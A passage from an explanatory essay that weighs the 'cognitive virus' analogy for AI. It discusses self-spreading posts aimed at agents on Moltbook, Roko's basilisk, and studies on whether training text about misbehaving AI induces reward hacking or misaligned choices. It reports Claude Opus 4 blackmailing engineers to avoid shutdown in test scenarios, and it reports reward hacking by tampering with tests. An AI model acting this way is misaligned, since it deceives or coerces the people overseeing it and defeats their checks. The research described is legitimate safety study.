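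The researchers also measured what share of agents would have to insist on the other word to overturn an established one. In the network with the most unequal numbers of links, the median was 3% if these agents had the most links, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they had the fewest. An attacker who could choose the best-connected positions would therefore need far fewer agents than one who placed them at random.

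Experiments with human groups have put the figure at 25%, according to Passaro and colleagues. That falls within the range earlier work found for LLMs, but the range is so wide, from 2% to 67% depending on the model, that the agreement means little. People and agents also have a reason to match each other's words even when nobody has persuaded them of anything, so these results are a better guide to conventions than to beliefs.

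### What happened on a real network

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that began in January 2026, offers a test outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched its posts up to mid-March and found that about 400 accounts had tried to get agents to spread something, in about 2,000 posts. They found no clear case in which a text kept passing from agent to agent.

In the most prominent attempt, a post contained a request for agents to write in a particular forum and repeat the request in everything they posted afterwards. Seven accounts, which posted in sync and probably belonged to one person, wrote most of the copies. A few other agents complied, but activity soon ended after the seven stopped. An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted a little longer without its main promoter, though the agents' human owners may have helped sustain it.

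Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, studied 42 forums on Moltbook and found that their vocabularies grew 34% further apart over about four months. New agents tended to join forums whose style already suited them, and those that fitted in stayed active for longer. Agents that stayed in a forum for a long time didn't change how they wrote. As with the users of Yahoo's messenger, similarity produced much of what looked like influence. The agents also seemed to have no long-term memory of their conversations, so they had little opportunity to pick up habits.

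Other studies of Moltbook disagree about how much agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) concludes that agents interact "without influence", whereas *MoltNet* (2026) finds that they adopt the norms of their forums and that early hostile posts lead to more conflict later in a thread. Both could be partly right if agents respond to the text in front of them but keep little of it afterwards.

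The figures on negative posts fit that reading. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) found that negative posts attracted 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. About 30% of replies to negative text were also negative, compared with 20% of all comments, so some negativity carried over. But that works out to about 0.5 negative comments per negative post, well below the 1 needed for negativity to sustain itself through replies. The researchers also found little sign that negativity carried over to the next day.

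### What carries over to people

Dawkins's two conditions for a good host are accurate copying and obedience to instructions. LLM agents meet both better than people do, because they can reproduce a page of text without a mistake and their makers train them to follow written instructions. If self-spreading texts struggle to spread even among agents on Moltbook, that is some reason to doubt that similar texts would easily cause epidemics among people. It is not a strong reason, because people have motives that agents lack, such as loyalty to a persona they believe is conscious.

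Other differences make it risky to apply the numbers to people:

- **Memory:** Wiping an agent's context and files removes an idea completely. A person can't be reset in this way, but can remember having heard the same pitch last week and be more suspicious of it.
- **Identical copies:** Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, so a text that works on one will probably work on many. A human population is more varied, and some people will usually resist.
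- **Editable instructions:** One paragraph can make an agent credulous, sceptical or almost immune. Nobody can rewrite a person's character so easily, so the effect of the warning says little about how well warnings work on people.

AI agents may differ from people even in the basic way they respond to peers. When Baumann and Starnini's agents had more contacts, a smaller fraction of those contacts had to share a post before the agents shared it too. The researchers cite a Skype study in which the fraction people needed didn't seem to depend on how many contacts they had, and Twitter research in which well-connected users were less likely to share any given message because more messages competed for their attention. The agents saw only one post at a time, so posts didn't compete for their attention.

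## Can an idea about AI be harmful merely to know?

Information can do harm even if almost nobody passes it on. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition doesn't require the information to be contagious.

Bostrom's typology has dozens of entries, and four are relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the combination of a bicycle lock. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Someone who hears that a cheap pen can open that brand of lock, for example, can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something people could already have found, as when a sign on an office fridge asks everyone to leave the cake alone. A psychological reaction hazard is a bad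 effect on the person who learns the information. For example, when work made Bostrom's father miss a big football match, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather always dropped hints about the result.

The spoiled match is the only example where someone was harmed merely by knowing something. The lock's combination can harm the bicycle's owner, but not the person who learns it. Ignorance can also protect people from threats because, as Bostrom points out, a blackmailer can't succeed until the target knows about the threat.

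Bostrom excludes false information from his definition of information hazards because many of the ways it causes harm are obvious. The belief that witches flew to sabbats was therefore not an information hazard in his sense, even though it led to people's deaths.

### Harm and spread

How much harm an idea does each time someone encounters it is a separate question from how readily it spreads.

| | People rarely pass it on | People readily pass it on |
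|---|---|---|
| Little harm per exposure | A stranger's shopping list | A catchphrase |
| Serious harm per exposure | A technical detail that would help someone build a weapon | True news that a bank is running out of cash |

Harm per exposure is an average across readers. Almost everyone who read the technical detail would do nothing with it, but one in a million might do something terrible. Spiral persona texts may belong in the same category, since they seem to have spread weakly but may have seriously harmed some readers.

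Suppose a text has N first readers, each reader passes it to R others on average, and each exposure does an average harm of h. If R is below 1, the total expected harm is:

N × h / (1 − R)

If 1,000 people read the text first, 10,000 eventually see it when R is 0.9, but only about 1,050 do when R is 0.05. Keeping the technical detail out of print therefore prevents nearly all of the harm, because few people would hear about it any other way. If R is above 1, as it could be for the news about the bank, a single leak may reach most of the town.

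### Roko's basilisk

The best-known claim that an idea about AI endangers its readers comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. The author was a user called Roko, and the idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A future superintelligent AI that wanted to help humanity could do more good if it existed sooner.
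2. People would work harder to build it if they expected it to punish those who had known about it and not helped.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to carry out such punishments.
4. The threat can't influence people who have never heard of it, so the AI has no reason to punish them.

If this were right, a person would be safe until they read the argument.

LessWrong's users broadly rejected the argument, according to *Roko's Basilisk*, an entry in the community's wiki. The main problem is the third step. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't bring it into existence sooner, so the punishment would just waste resources.

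Some decision theories recommend keeping a commitment after it has stopped being useful. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. They can still cooperate if each can predict that the other will cooperate only with someone who does the same. An agent that keeps promises for this reason might also keep threats. But a threat is worth making only if the victim would give in to it, so a person who ignores all such threats gives the AI no reason to make one. The wiki entry adds that this kind of blackmail would need a lot of shared information and trust. Nobody in 2010 could inspect an unbuilt AI to see whether it would punish them.

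The Daily Omnivore's *Roko's Basilisk* (2023) reports that the basilisk has been compared to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. A standard objection to Pascal is that a different god might punish believers. Likewise, a future AI might punish people who had rushed to build it, and there is no obvious reason to fear that AI less than one that punishes people who didn't help build it.

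LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called Roko an idiot in the comments and argued that thinking in detail about blackmail by a superintelligence is the only thing that could give it a motive to follow through. He then removed the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. In 2015 he said he had never thought the argument was correct, but had worried that it resembled a large class of other ideas that might be dangerous and could benefit no one.

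The evidence of actual harm is thin. Roko's post, as quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, mentioned one person at an AI research institute who had terrible nightmares about this kind of punishment. Later accounts dismissed reports of widespread panic as exaggerated. If the argument is wrong, the basilisk isn't an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, though a false idea can still distress someone.

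The ban probably made the idea famous. Bostrom had warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* shows how widely known the basilisk eventually became. Nobody can know how many people would have heard of it without the ban, since a story about an AI that tortures its readers might have spread anyway. But Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake", according to another encyclopedia entry, *Roko's basilisk*.

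### Does writing about bad AI produce bad AI?

An idea about AI might also do harm when the reader is an AI. LLM training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, it learns to behave as a helpful assistant. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed that a model trained on predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals is more likely to adopt such goals. Turner calls this still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, but several teams have now tested it.

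In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether documents that only describe reward hacking can make a model more likely to do it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that marks the answers. The researchers trained pretrained models further on documents that claimed Claude often does this but didn't demonstrate it. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents that claimed Claude never does it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic post-training almost entirely removed the worst effects, such as tampering with tests, but some milder ones survived.

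In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale by comparing four models whose training text differed in its content about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

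| Training text | Misaligned choices, on topics the invented documents covered | Misaligned choices, on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones hurt. Random answers would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the documents about bad AI only moved the model from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing. Those documents made no difference on the other questions. Removing text about AI did help, but the filter took out most discussion of AI, so gloomy stories may not account for all of the improvement.

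All four models then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. However, some of the harm lasted when they added the documents about badly behaved AI late in training.

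Anthropic's researchers have applied the theory to a real failure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a more technical account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in post-training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They conclude that when the model had to act on its own with tools, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, "most likely" from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

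Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) puts the science-fiction explanation in its headline, but that explanation is the weakest part of the argument. Training on stories about well-behaved AI could reduce blackmail even if stories about evil AI hadn't caused it. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes fiction about evil AI, then give both the same post-training.

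What a model learns from documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (roughly 140 million words) describing AIs that follow a fair-minded charter instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that rate fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

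The same thing happened in reverse to a model trained on documents about maximising profit. It made the profitable choice 92% of the time with the original examples and 46% after a similar change. Baines and colleagues also cite a finding by OpenAI researchers that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. So a little post-training can probably undo the influence of bad stories if it covers the right situations, which Claude's had not.

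The experiments also used far more text than one author could write. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect within about 59 million tokens, the length of nearly 9,000 essays of 5,000 words each. Even when Tice and colleagues added documents only late in training, they used about 500 million tokens, or 75,000 such essays.

For this to count as contagion, bad behaviour by AI would also have to produce more text about bad AI, which would then influence later models. It does produce some text, as when Claude's blackmail was widely reported. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this influence in their experiments by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail results. But nobody has measured whether one episode of bad behaviour leads to another in this way.

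### The publication dilemma

Anyone who studies an idea that spreads may help it spread by describing it, but keeping it secret prevents other people from criticising it or warning about it.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post responding to Hu and colleagues' results, argues for some secrecy. It warns that a public description of a new way for AI to cause harm could end up in training data and make that harm more likely. Bostrom's reason for caution is that public discussion of a society's worst vulnerabilities shows an attacker where to look.

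The forum post also acknowledges that restricting public discussion would make it harder for researchers outside the big AI companies to work on the most serious risks, and would stop public forums from pooling what many people know. It concludes that most discussion should probably stay public, with exceptions for risks that are new, highly non-obvious or especially horrific.

The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario about misaligned AI and defends writing openly about the subject. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that one more story makes little difference. If the problem turns out to be serious, AI companies can clean their training data, which is more practical than persuading everyone to stop talking about AI risk.

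A commenter replied that an AI in a situation its post-training didn't cover might fall back on characters from its pretraining. Anthropic explains the blackmail in essentially the same way, so the AI Futures Project probably underrates pretraining. But Anthropic fixed the problem with better training, and its researchers could hardly have done that without describing the behaviour in detail. Openness has also protected AI agents. In the *Mind Viruses* experiments, a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped most of the texts.

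Secrecy can also prevent rebuttal. When LessWrong banned discussion of the basilisk, people could still find versions of the argument elsewhere, but those best placed to explain its flaws couldn't do so on the site. Bostrom notes that when partial information is the danger, the best response may be to provide more. That works for a bad argument, which people can rebut, but further details of a weapon design only increase the danger.

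His distinction between data and ideas partly solves this problem. A researcher can report that a text persuaded half of the agents that read it to copy it, and explain roughly how, without printing the text, but then nobody else can check the result. Tice and colleagues instead released about 11 billion tokens of their invented documents, including the ones about badly behaved AI.

Other precautions concern AI models' training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests filtering out "AI doom" text. This might make models less capable, so it also suggests training a separate version, with stronger safeguards, to help with safety research. Judging by Tice and colleagues' results, adding examples of AI behaving well may work better than filtering, and Anthropic now trains Claude on such documents.

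Website owners can also try to keep such text away from the programs that collect training data. A commenter on Turner's post thought they had a responsibility to do so, while another doubted that self-censorship would matter among trillions of tokens. One reader of the forum post about threat models decided to look into proposing or adding controls to the software behind LessWrong and similar sites, most likely by showing posts only to logged-in users. That would keep out many scrapers, but anyone with an account could still read and rebut an argument.

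## Where does the comparison with a biological virus break down?

An analogy can be wrong in many ways and still produce good predictions. For example, engineers model heavy traffic as a fluid, even though drivers react to what they see ahead. AI differs from a virus in many ways, but a difference matters here only if accounting for it would change the cognitive virus model's predictions.

### People choose AI because it is useful

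Most people who use a chatbot chose to, usually because it saves them work, whereas nobody chooses to catch the flu. According to Diario de Cultura's *Científicos alertan que la IA puede actuar como un “virus cognitivo”* (2026), Solé and his colleagues reply that a biological virus isn't always harmful, since it can be a mutualist (which benefits its host) or an evolutionary partner rather than a pathogen. The human body, for example, builds the placenta with the help of a gene that came from an ancient virus. The equations also have no term for harm, so the transmission rate would be the same whether AI made its users better or worse off.

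Even if AI is useful to each person, widespread use can have a bad outcome for everyone. If a university grades on a curve, one student who lets a chatbot write the coursework will move up the ranking. If all the students do it, the ranking barely changes and none of them learns to write. People could therefore choose AI for sensible reasons and still end up in the mass dependence that the model describes.

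But choice does make lock-in less secure. Unlike someone with flu, an AI user can decide to stop if the tool disappoints them. In the reduced model from earlier, with social pressure at 0.45 a month, use can hold steady at about 70% of the population if 10% of users a month give up AI for reasons of their own. If a bad update raised that figure to 15%, use would die out. The abandonment rate is fixed in the model, so the prediction of lasting dependence relies on AI staying about as attractive as it is now.

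### A virus has no owner

Companies own, advertise and alter their chatbots, and can withdraw them. A company can change a chatbot for 100 million users overnight, whereas a new variant of a virus starts in one patient and has to spread from there. Even if its cases doubled every three and a half days with nothing to slow them, the variant would need about three months to reach that many people.

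Defenders of the epidemic model can answer that epidemiologists already deal with changing transmission rates. Measles spreads more slowly when schools close for the summer, so modellers let the rate vary with the date. Defenders can also point out that no company controls all AI technology. If one AI model disappears, its users can move to a rival or to a model that anyone can download and run.

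Both replies are fair, but a rate that varies with the date only describes a company's decisions after the fact. Companies also react to what users do, which makes the model's main predictions hard to test. Suppose a government persuaded employers to stop requiring AI, and people went on using it as much as before. In the model, this would be hysteresis, because too few independent colleagues remained to help anyone quit. But the company might have noticed the drop in business customers and halved its price. Similarly, a sudden jump in use could be a tipping point or the result of a free version. So having an owner does change the predictions, and anyone testing the model would need to record prices, updates and marketing alongside the number of users.

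### What gets copied?

A cell infected with flu makes more flu viruses. When someone starts using ChatGPT, the habit of using it has spread to one more person, but the LLM stays on the company's servers and makes no copy of itself.

The proposal already allows for this difference, since it describes LLMs as culturally transmitted technologies. The equations require only that one case leads to another, by whatever means, so the difference does not undermine predictions about the number of users.

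It matters much more for predictions about evolution. The flu in the tenth patient descends from the flu in the first, so a mutation that helps it spread can become common. If one colleague shows another a clever way to word requests, the trick is passed on as part of the habit of using the chatbot, but the chatbot itself doesn't change. Chatbots change when companies retrain them, partly to produce answers that people prefer, which is more like breeding dogs than like an outbreak. Predictions about how parasites evolve might therefore apply to text that promotes its own copying, such as the seeds that bring out spiral personas, but not to ChatGPT.

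In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (CRS, 2025) prefers to compare LLMs with writing, printing and sound recording. He regards them all as cultural technologies, which change how culture passes between people, and credits the comparison to the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, how AI affects the spread of other ideas is more interesting to predict than how many people use it. Printing presses spread across Europe, but they mattered mainly because they changed how everything else spread, including the *Hammer of Witches*.

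Solé and his colleagues also place LLMs in a long line of tools that move thinking outside the head, but they disagree with Shalizi about what is new. Tangermann quotes them as writing that this external machinery is becoming "increasingly active and agent-like", while Shalizi and his co-authors argue that people should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents. The comparison with print fits a chatbot that retrieves and rewords what others have written. It fits less well when someone hands an AI agent a whole job, which no printing press could do. Even so, the comparison raises the question of which ideas spread further once people get so much of their information through LLMs. The epidemic model leaves that question out.

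### Infection by degrees

Doctors can usually say whether a person has measles, but it is much harder to say whether someone has "caught" AI dependence, because dependence comes in degrees and varies between tasks. A translator might have an LLM write every email but never use it to translate.

Solé replied to Primary that the model's groups are "coarse-grained states, not clinical labels". This is a reasonable but limited defence. Epidemiologists also put mild and severe flu cases in the same compartment, and the results are good enough if the people in it behave roughly alike.

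The number of people counted as dependent on AI changes with how researchers combine results across skills. Suppose they test five skills and find that 20% of people depend on AI for each one. If depending on AI for one skill makes a person no more or less likely to depend on it for another, about 67% of people depend on it for at least one skill, but only about 3 in 10,000 depend on it for all five.

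A defender of the model could run it separately for each skill, which would solve the counting problem but weaken the main warning. Writing might reach a tipping point at one level of social pressure and programming at another, so society would go through several limited shifts instead of one general collapse. A general collapse would require dependence in one skill to cause dependence in others. The model assumes this because it has only one dependent state, but the experiments on skill loss have tested one skill at a time.

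### Can people be fooled more easily by AI?

People can refuse to believe what they read. In 2010, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and several colleagues used the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental habits by which people check sources and claims before believing them. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) explains that people do this checking while they are still taking in the message. They consider whether the speaker knows the subject, means well and has been right before. They also notice hesitation and misplaced confidence, and compare the claim with what they already know.

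The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that these defences work well. Most campaigns of propaganda, advertising and religious conversion have had little success, and people are especially sceptical of new claims that conflict with their beliefs or come from unfamiliar sources. He also thinks people often profess beliefs that they don't act on. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumour that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. One man turned up with a rifle to rescue them, but other believers merely left the restaurant bad reviews online.

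If Mercier is right, an idea has no fixed transmission rate, because its chance of spreading depends on who is telling whom. This is a bigger problem for accounts in which AI's opinions spread like a virus than for the cognitive virus model. That model concerns the habit of using AI, and people need little vigilance to find out whether a chatbot saves them time.

Andrew Maynard, who studies the social effects of new technologies, argues that helpful chatbots can get past these defences without deceiving anyone. He attributes this to "honest non-signals", which are real qualities, such as fluency, that would be good evidence of trustworthiness in a person but aren't in an AI. Suppose half the people who write about tax law are experts, and that experts write fluently 90% of the time and everyone else 30% of the time. Then 75% of fluent answers come from experts. An LLM writes fluently whether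 its answer is right or wrong, so readers can't use its fluency to judge the answer.

Warmth has the same problem. A friend who spends an hour on someone's question has given up an hour, while a chatbot gives up nothing by being patient. Chatbots also have no obvious motive, such as a sales commission, that would put people on their guard. Maynard adds two more ways vigilance might fail. Training on human preferences makes models flatter their users, and users may rely on the AI itself to check whether an argument is good or a source reliable. He compares the result to a healthy immune system failing to recognise a new germ.

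Maynard doesn't think this is always bad. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may get legal information from a chatbot, and accepting it easily does no harm if it is accurate. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, are making an important decision, know the subject well, compare several sources or keep seeing the AI make mistakes.

He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and the persuasion experiments described earlier support only part of it. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, as one would expect if people were judging by fluency. But the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it supplied, not from any special ability to get past people's defences.

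The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues also provides some evidence against Maynard's argument. People should be least suspicious of an everyday assistant that gives no sign of trying to persuade them, yet that assistant changed opinions far less than an openly persuasive chatbot did. However, the assistant also made fewer and shorter arguments, which could explain the difference. A better test would give everyone the same argument at the same length and tell only half of them that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

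Maynard suggests that clever people may be more vulnerable. They tend to use AI more, may trust themselves to spot its errors, and can find better reasons for whatever it has led them to believe. He cites research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who were good with numbers were more politically polarised than others, because they used their skill selectively to defend their own side. Maynard calls the idea speculation and accepts that heavy use might equally teach people when to distrust a chatbot.

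People can learn new kinds of suspicion. Maynard notes that they came to distrust advertising over the twentieth century, and podcasters seem to have dropped "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI. The podcasters' response shows that people's defences can change within a couple of years, although recognising an AI's style isn't the same as spotting its mistakes. A viral model with a constant transmission rate would leave out this change and would probably overestimate how far an AI's opinions spread.

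### Refrigerators and toothbrushes

Some readers of the cognitive virus paper objected that its model would fit anything popular. People get the idea of owning a refrigerator or a toothbrush from other people, so by this reasoning both would be viruses.

Bass tested his model of imitation and advertising on eleven products, including the electric refrigerator. If the same kind of curve fits both refrigerators and chatbots, a good fit can't show that chatbots are like a virus in any interesting sense.

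But refrigerators also became harder to do without as more people bought them. Before electric refrigerators, many households kept food cold with blocks of ice delivered to the door. As more of their neighbours bought refrigerators, ice deliveries became less worthwhile and eventually stopped. Solé and his colleagues assume this kind of feedback for independent thinking. Toothbrushes don't have it, because a person who doesn't brush is no worse off when the neighbours do.

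The objection therefore works against only one half of the model, the claim that people pick up AI from each other, which is true of almost any popular product. The other half, that life without AI gets harder as fewer people live that way, is more specific and could turn out to be false. Even if it is true, it isn't necessarily alarming, since few people miss having ice delivered now that they have refrigerators.

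### What the viral model would have to get right

Envisioning describes the cognitive virus as an epidemiological process "rather than a simple adoption curve". To justify the extra machinery, the model has to predict something that an ordinary adoption model does not. The Bass model needs a small change before the two can compete, because nobody in it ever gives up the product. With a rate d at which users quit, the share of users C follows:

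dC/dt = (p + qC)(1 − C) − d·C

As before, p is outside influence and q is imitation. Whenever p is above zero, this equation has exactly one steady level of use. Suppose p is 0.01 a month, d is 0.1, and q rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and later falls back. Use starts at a steady 78%, climbs to 82% and returns to 78%. In the reduced viral model, the same rise in social pressure takes use from almost nothing to 78%, and use settles at 70% after the pressure falls back. Someone who saw only the final levels could not tell which model was right, because the two levels are fairly similar.

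| What researchers could look for | Adoption model with quitting | Cognitive virus model |
|---|---|---|
| Use as the pressure slowly rises | Climbs gradually | Stays low, then jumps |
| Use when the pressure falls back | Returns by the same path | Stays high until the pressure is much lower |
| Similar offices under the same pressure | Settle at similar levels | May settle at either a low or a high level |
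| Skills of people who avoid AI in a heavy-use office | Unaffected | Decline, as they get less practice and support |

The third row is probably the easiest to check, because it requires only a survey of many offices at one time. Experiments with AI agents show what the pattern looks like. When Banerjee and Moghaddas used a model from the French company Mistral, believable weather forecasts always caught on in a group of agents and far-fetched ones never did. The groups split only in a narrow band around 34°C, where the forecast caught on in some and not in others. A split among offices would be harder to interpret, since it might only mean that some employers had bought an AI assistant and others had not.

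Even a clear tipping point wouldn't show that AI is much like a virus. Some products, such as telephones, become more useful as more people have them, and economists can explain their sudden take-off and lock-in without mentioning disease. The effect in the last row of the table, where people who never use AI lose skills because their colleagues use it, is more distinctive. Neither imitation nor the usefulness of a shared network would explain that effect by itself, so if it occurs, the proposal has identified something new. The experiment suggested earlier, with randomly chosen teams, would test for it.

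### What the word does to readers

The word "virus" also affects how people understand the research. One precedent is "infodemic", which the commentator David Rothkopf coined in 2003, during the SARS outbreak. The World Health Organization popularised it in 2020 as a name for the flood of true and false information about COVID-19. In *Autopsy of a Metaphor* (2021), Felix Simon and Chico Camargo trace the term's history and argue that information does not spread like a virus, that the term lumps together several kinds of social behaviour, and that it helped create the impression of a phenomenon for which concrete evidence was patchy.

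*Misinformation on Misinformation* (Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, 2023) points out that researchers often count how many people viewed or shared a false story. But people don't believe everything they see online, and they may share a story to make fun of it. Much misinformation also reaches people who already agree with it. Treating every exposure as an infection therefore exaggerates how many minds misinformation has changed.

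These criticisms apply only partly to the cognitive virus. Solé and his colleagues count people who use AI, which is easier to observe than belief, and they don't treat every user as dependent. But their single transmission rate combines different kinds of influence. Counting chatbot users also has the same weakness as counting views, because it includes people who ask for a recipe once a month.

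Much of the press coverage in September 2026 was more alarming than the paper. Tangermann's article in Futurism had the line "They're infecting us — and actively making us dumber" beneath its headline, although the researchers had not measured anyone's intelligence. Killian (2026), in *Are LLMs Rotting Your Brain?*, says that the paper is not an experimental study and that it argues more about effects on whole populations than about rotting brains. Killian also says that earlier research had already shown the damage to individuals, but that claim is far too strong because some students in the trials described earlier learned more with an AI tutor than without one.

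Other outlets were more careful. Diario de Cultura republished an article from the news site Infobae with a headline about scientists raising the alarm, but the text directly below the headline explains that the comparison does not present AI as a disease. News Millenium wrote in its headline that scientists were modelling LLMs as a cognitive virus to study how they spread, and KopalniaWiedzy.pl translated the paper's title. In late November, Primary published Solé's qualifications at length, but under a warning of "irreversible technological reliance". In the model, however, dependent people can recover, and hysteresis makes a shift harder to reverse but not impossible.

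Solé and Ruffini share the blame with journalists. They chose the title, and in their abstract they warn of "runaway dynamics" and "abrupt losses in cognitive competence" without mentioning that they assumed the loss of competence for illustration. A reader of the abstract alone could reasonably take it for a finding. Retellings can also drop qualifications. In the abstract, they propose that the spread of LLMs "can be understood through a viral analogy", but the one-line summary above it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, describes LLM adoption as spreading "like a virus".

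Nobody seems to have tested what readers conclude from such coverage. An experiment could give people the same article under one of two headlines, about either a "cognitive virus" or a "self-reinforcing habit", then ask whether the researchers had measured a loss of skill in anyone.

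## Does treating AI influence as a disease suggest remedies that work?

Health officials can slow an epidemic by reducing contacts, vaccinating people and treating the sick. Solé and Ruffini propose similar measures for AI, which they call cognitive immunisation. These would reduce transmission and make dependence easier to reverse, without requiring people to avoid AI. News Millenium lists the measures they consider: doing some tasks unaided, taking planned breaks, keeping up skills that need no LLM, checking answers, reasoning actively, and teaching with the LLM as a support.

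### What each measure changes in the model

| Public-health measure | Counterpart for AI | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing contacts | Less pressure to use AI at work and school | Lowers social pressure, m |
| Vaccination | Unaided practice, and tools that make users reason | Slows the move from autonomous use to dependence |
| Treatment | Retraining, and rules that make professionals verify results | Speeds the return from dependence to autonomy |
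| Helping people quit | Planned breaks, and alternatives to AI | Raises the abandonment rate, d |
| No close counterpart | Schools and employers that reward independent work | Raises reinforcement, r |

The rows overlap somewhat. Primary lists friction in software as something that helps dependent people recover, but friction would presumably also stop some autonomous users from becoming dependent.

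In the earlier example, 75% of the population used AI and about 19% depended on it. If unaided practice halved the rate at which people became dependent, dependence would fall to about 11%, with just as many people using AI. Doubling the recovery rate would have the same effect. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, the original analysis similarly concluded that society can limit dependence without making AI less popular.

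The argument for acting early comes from the tipping point. In the reduced model with m at 0.55, AI use climbs from almost nothing to 78%. Two measures that look equally good beforehand turn out very differently afterwards:

| Measure | If AI use is still rare | If 78% already use AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Climbs to 78% | Stays at 78% |
| Raise r from 0.4 to 0.5 | Dies out | Falls to 77% |
| Raise d from 0.1 to 0.2 | Dies out | Dies out |

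Once AI is widespread, rewarding independent work does almost nothing, because so few independent people are left to support each other. Making it easier to stop using AI still works. AI is already so widely used that the right-hand column probably applies to many offices and universities. If so, helping people stop would be the better remedy there.

However, all of this depends on a tipping point that nobody has observed. The reduced model also has no lock-in when employers and phone makers bring in more than a small share of users, so acting late then works as well as acting early. A simpler reason to act early with children is that a child who never learned to write has no lost skill to recover through practice, as an adult can.

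"Immunisation" also overstates what these measures do. A vaccinated person stays protected without doing anything, whereas the benefit of unaided practice, like that of exercise, fades when people stop. Vaccination often protects other people too, by stopping transmission, but someone who keeps up their own skills can still persuade a colleague to try ChatGPT.

Tools that make users reason have the best evidence, since the mathematics tutor in Turkey that gave hints largely avoided the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot. Rosen (2026) similarly reports in *Is AI making us dumber?* that tools that guide people may help them keep their skills. The evidence for planned breaks is little more than the diaries of the ten people who gave up LLMs for four days.

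Oakley describes a proposal in the journal *Nature Medicine* for training doctors in stages. Students would first learn without AI, then practise catching errors their teachers had planted in an AI's answers, and only then work with AI freely. The planted errors are the part most like a vaccine, because students meet a mistake safely before they meet one that could hurt a patient. Psychologists have tested this kind of exposure on persuasion since the 1960s.

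### A weakened dose of a bad argument

The psychologist William McGuire thought that people could easily lose beliefs they had never heard challenged, much as someone raised in a germ-free home might have little resistance to disease. In 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that almost every student held, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments for a belief, while others read a few arguments against it, each with a refutation. Two days later, they all read a stronger attack on the belief.

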